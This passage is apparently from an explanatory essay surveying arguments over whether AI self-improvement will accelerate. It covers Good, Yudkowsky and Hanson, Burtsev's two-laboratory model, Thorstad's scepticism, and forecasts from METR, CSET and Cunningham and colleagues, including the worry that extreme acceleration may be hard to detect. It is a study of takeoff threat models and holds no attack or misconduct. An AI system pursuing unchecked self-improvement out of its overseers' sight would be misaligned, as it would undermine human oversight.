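The method raises the limit on improvement but doesn't remove it. Evaluators can change, but the method selects them using a fixed collection of human decisions, and an evaluator that matched all of those decisions would have nothing left to gain. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that adversarial examples, like the rejected papers, will improve evaluators further. They didn't measure whether later gains came faster than earlier ones, so the results show that the loop runs for longer, but not that it accelerates.

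### Will self-improvement accelerate?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that his argument concerns feedback in technological development, which may involve people and many separate systems. It doesn't require a program that edits its own code. The argument's weakness is that machines could keep improving one another at a falling rate if each better machine is much harder to design than the last.

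Yudkowsky has tried to fill this gap. In an early version of the argument, from 1996, he supposed that human researchers double computing speed every two years. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the whole series would finish within four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, which the findings of Bloom and colleagues contradict. But their ratio of about 5 for chips would still allow acceleration. A better objection is that faster thinking wouldn't proportionally shorten the time it takes to build factories and test chips.

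He later also argued from evolution. Natural selection turned brains like a chimpanzee's into human ones within a few million years, with no sign that each further improvement took far longer than the last. People then transformed the world while their brains hardly changed. An AI system that could improve its own thinking would have an advantage that human scientists have never had.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, interprets the same history differently. He thinks human progress came mostly from knowledge and tools that accumulated across whole societies, not from a single insight into intelligence. He expects AI to advance the same way, through many small improvements that spread between groups, so that no single system would leave the rest of the world behind. Lenat had drawn a related lesson from EURISKO, that a program needs to know a great deal before it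 can learn well. He spent the following decades building Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge, for that reason.

Hanson doubts that one system would take off alone, but he has also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a month or less. Burtsev's model shows how both views could be partly right. Suppose that a gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 times as much further gain at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Small improvements spreading between them could then drive the acceleration.

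The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical of acceleration in general. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. He also points to fields such as chess, where computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only at a roughly steady rate. If exponential growth in computing power produces only steady progress, he sees little reason to expect progress to keep accelerating.

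The last argument depends on how one measures performance. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. Neither measures how much a better AI system speeds up research, which is what the growth equation requires. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem because their condition multiplies the effect of algorithms on the index by the effect of the index on research. Stretching the scale makes the first effect larger and the second smaller, leaving their product unchanged.

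Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and ideas getting harder to find are more difficult to answer, and the estimates so far favour him, though not by a wide margin. In 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters.

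Crossing the threshold might also be hard to notice. In Burtsev's model, a loop with a reproduction number just above 1 amplifies gains so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for figures that would make the estimates much firmer, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they split research spending between people and computers, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.
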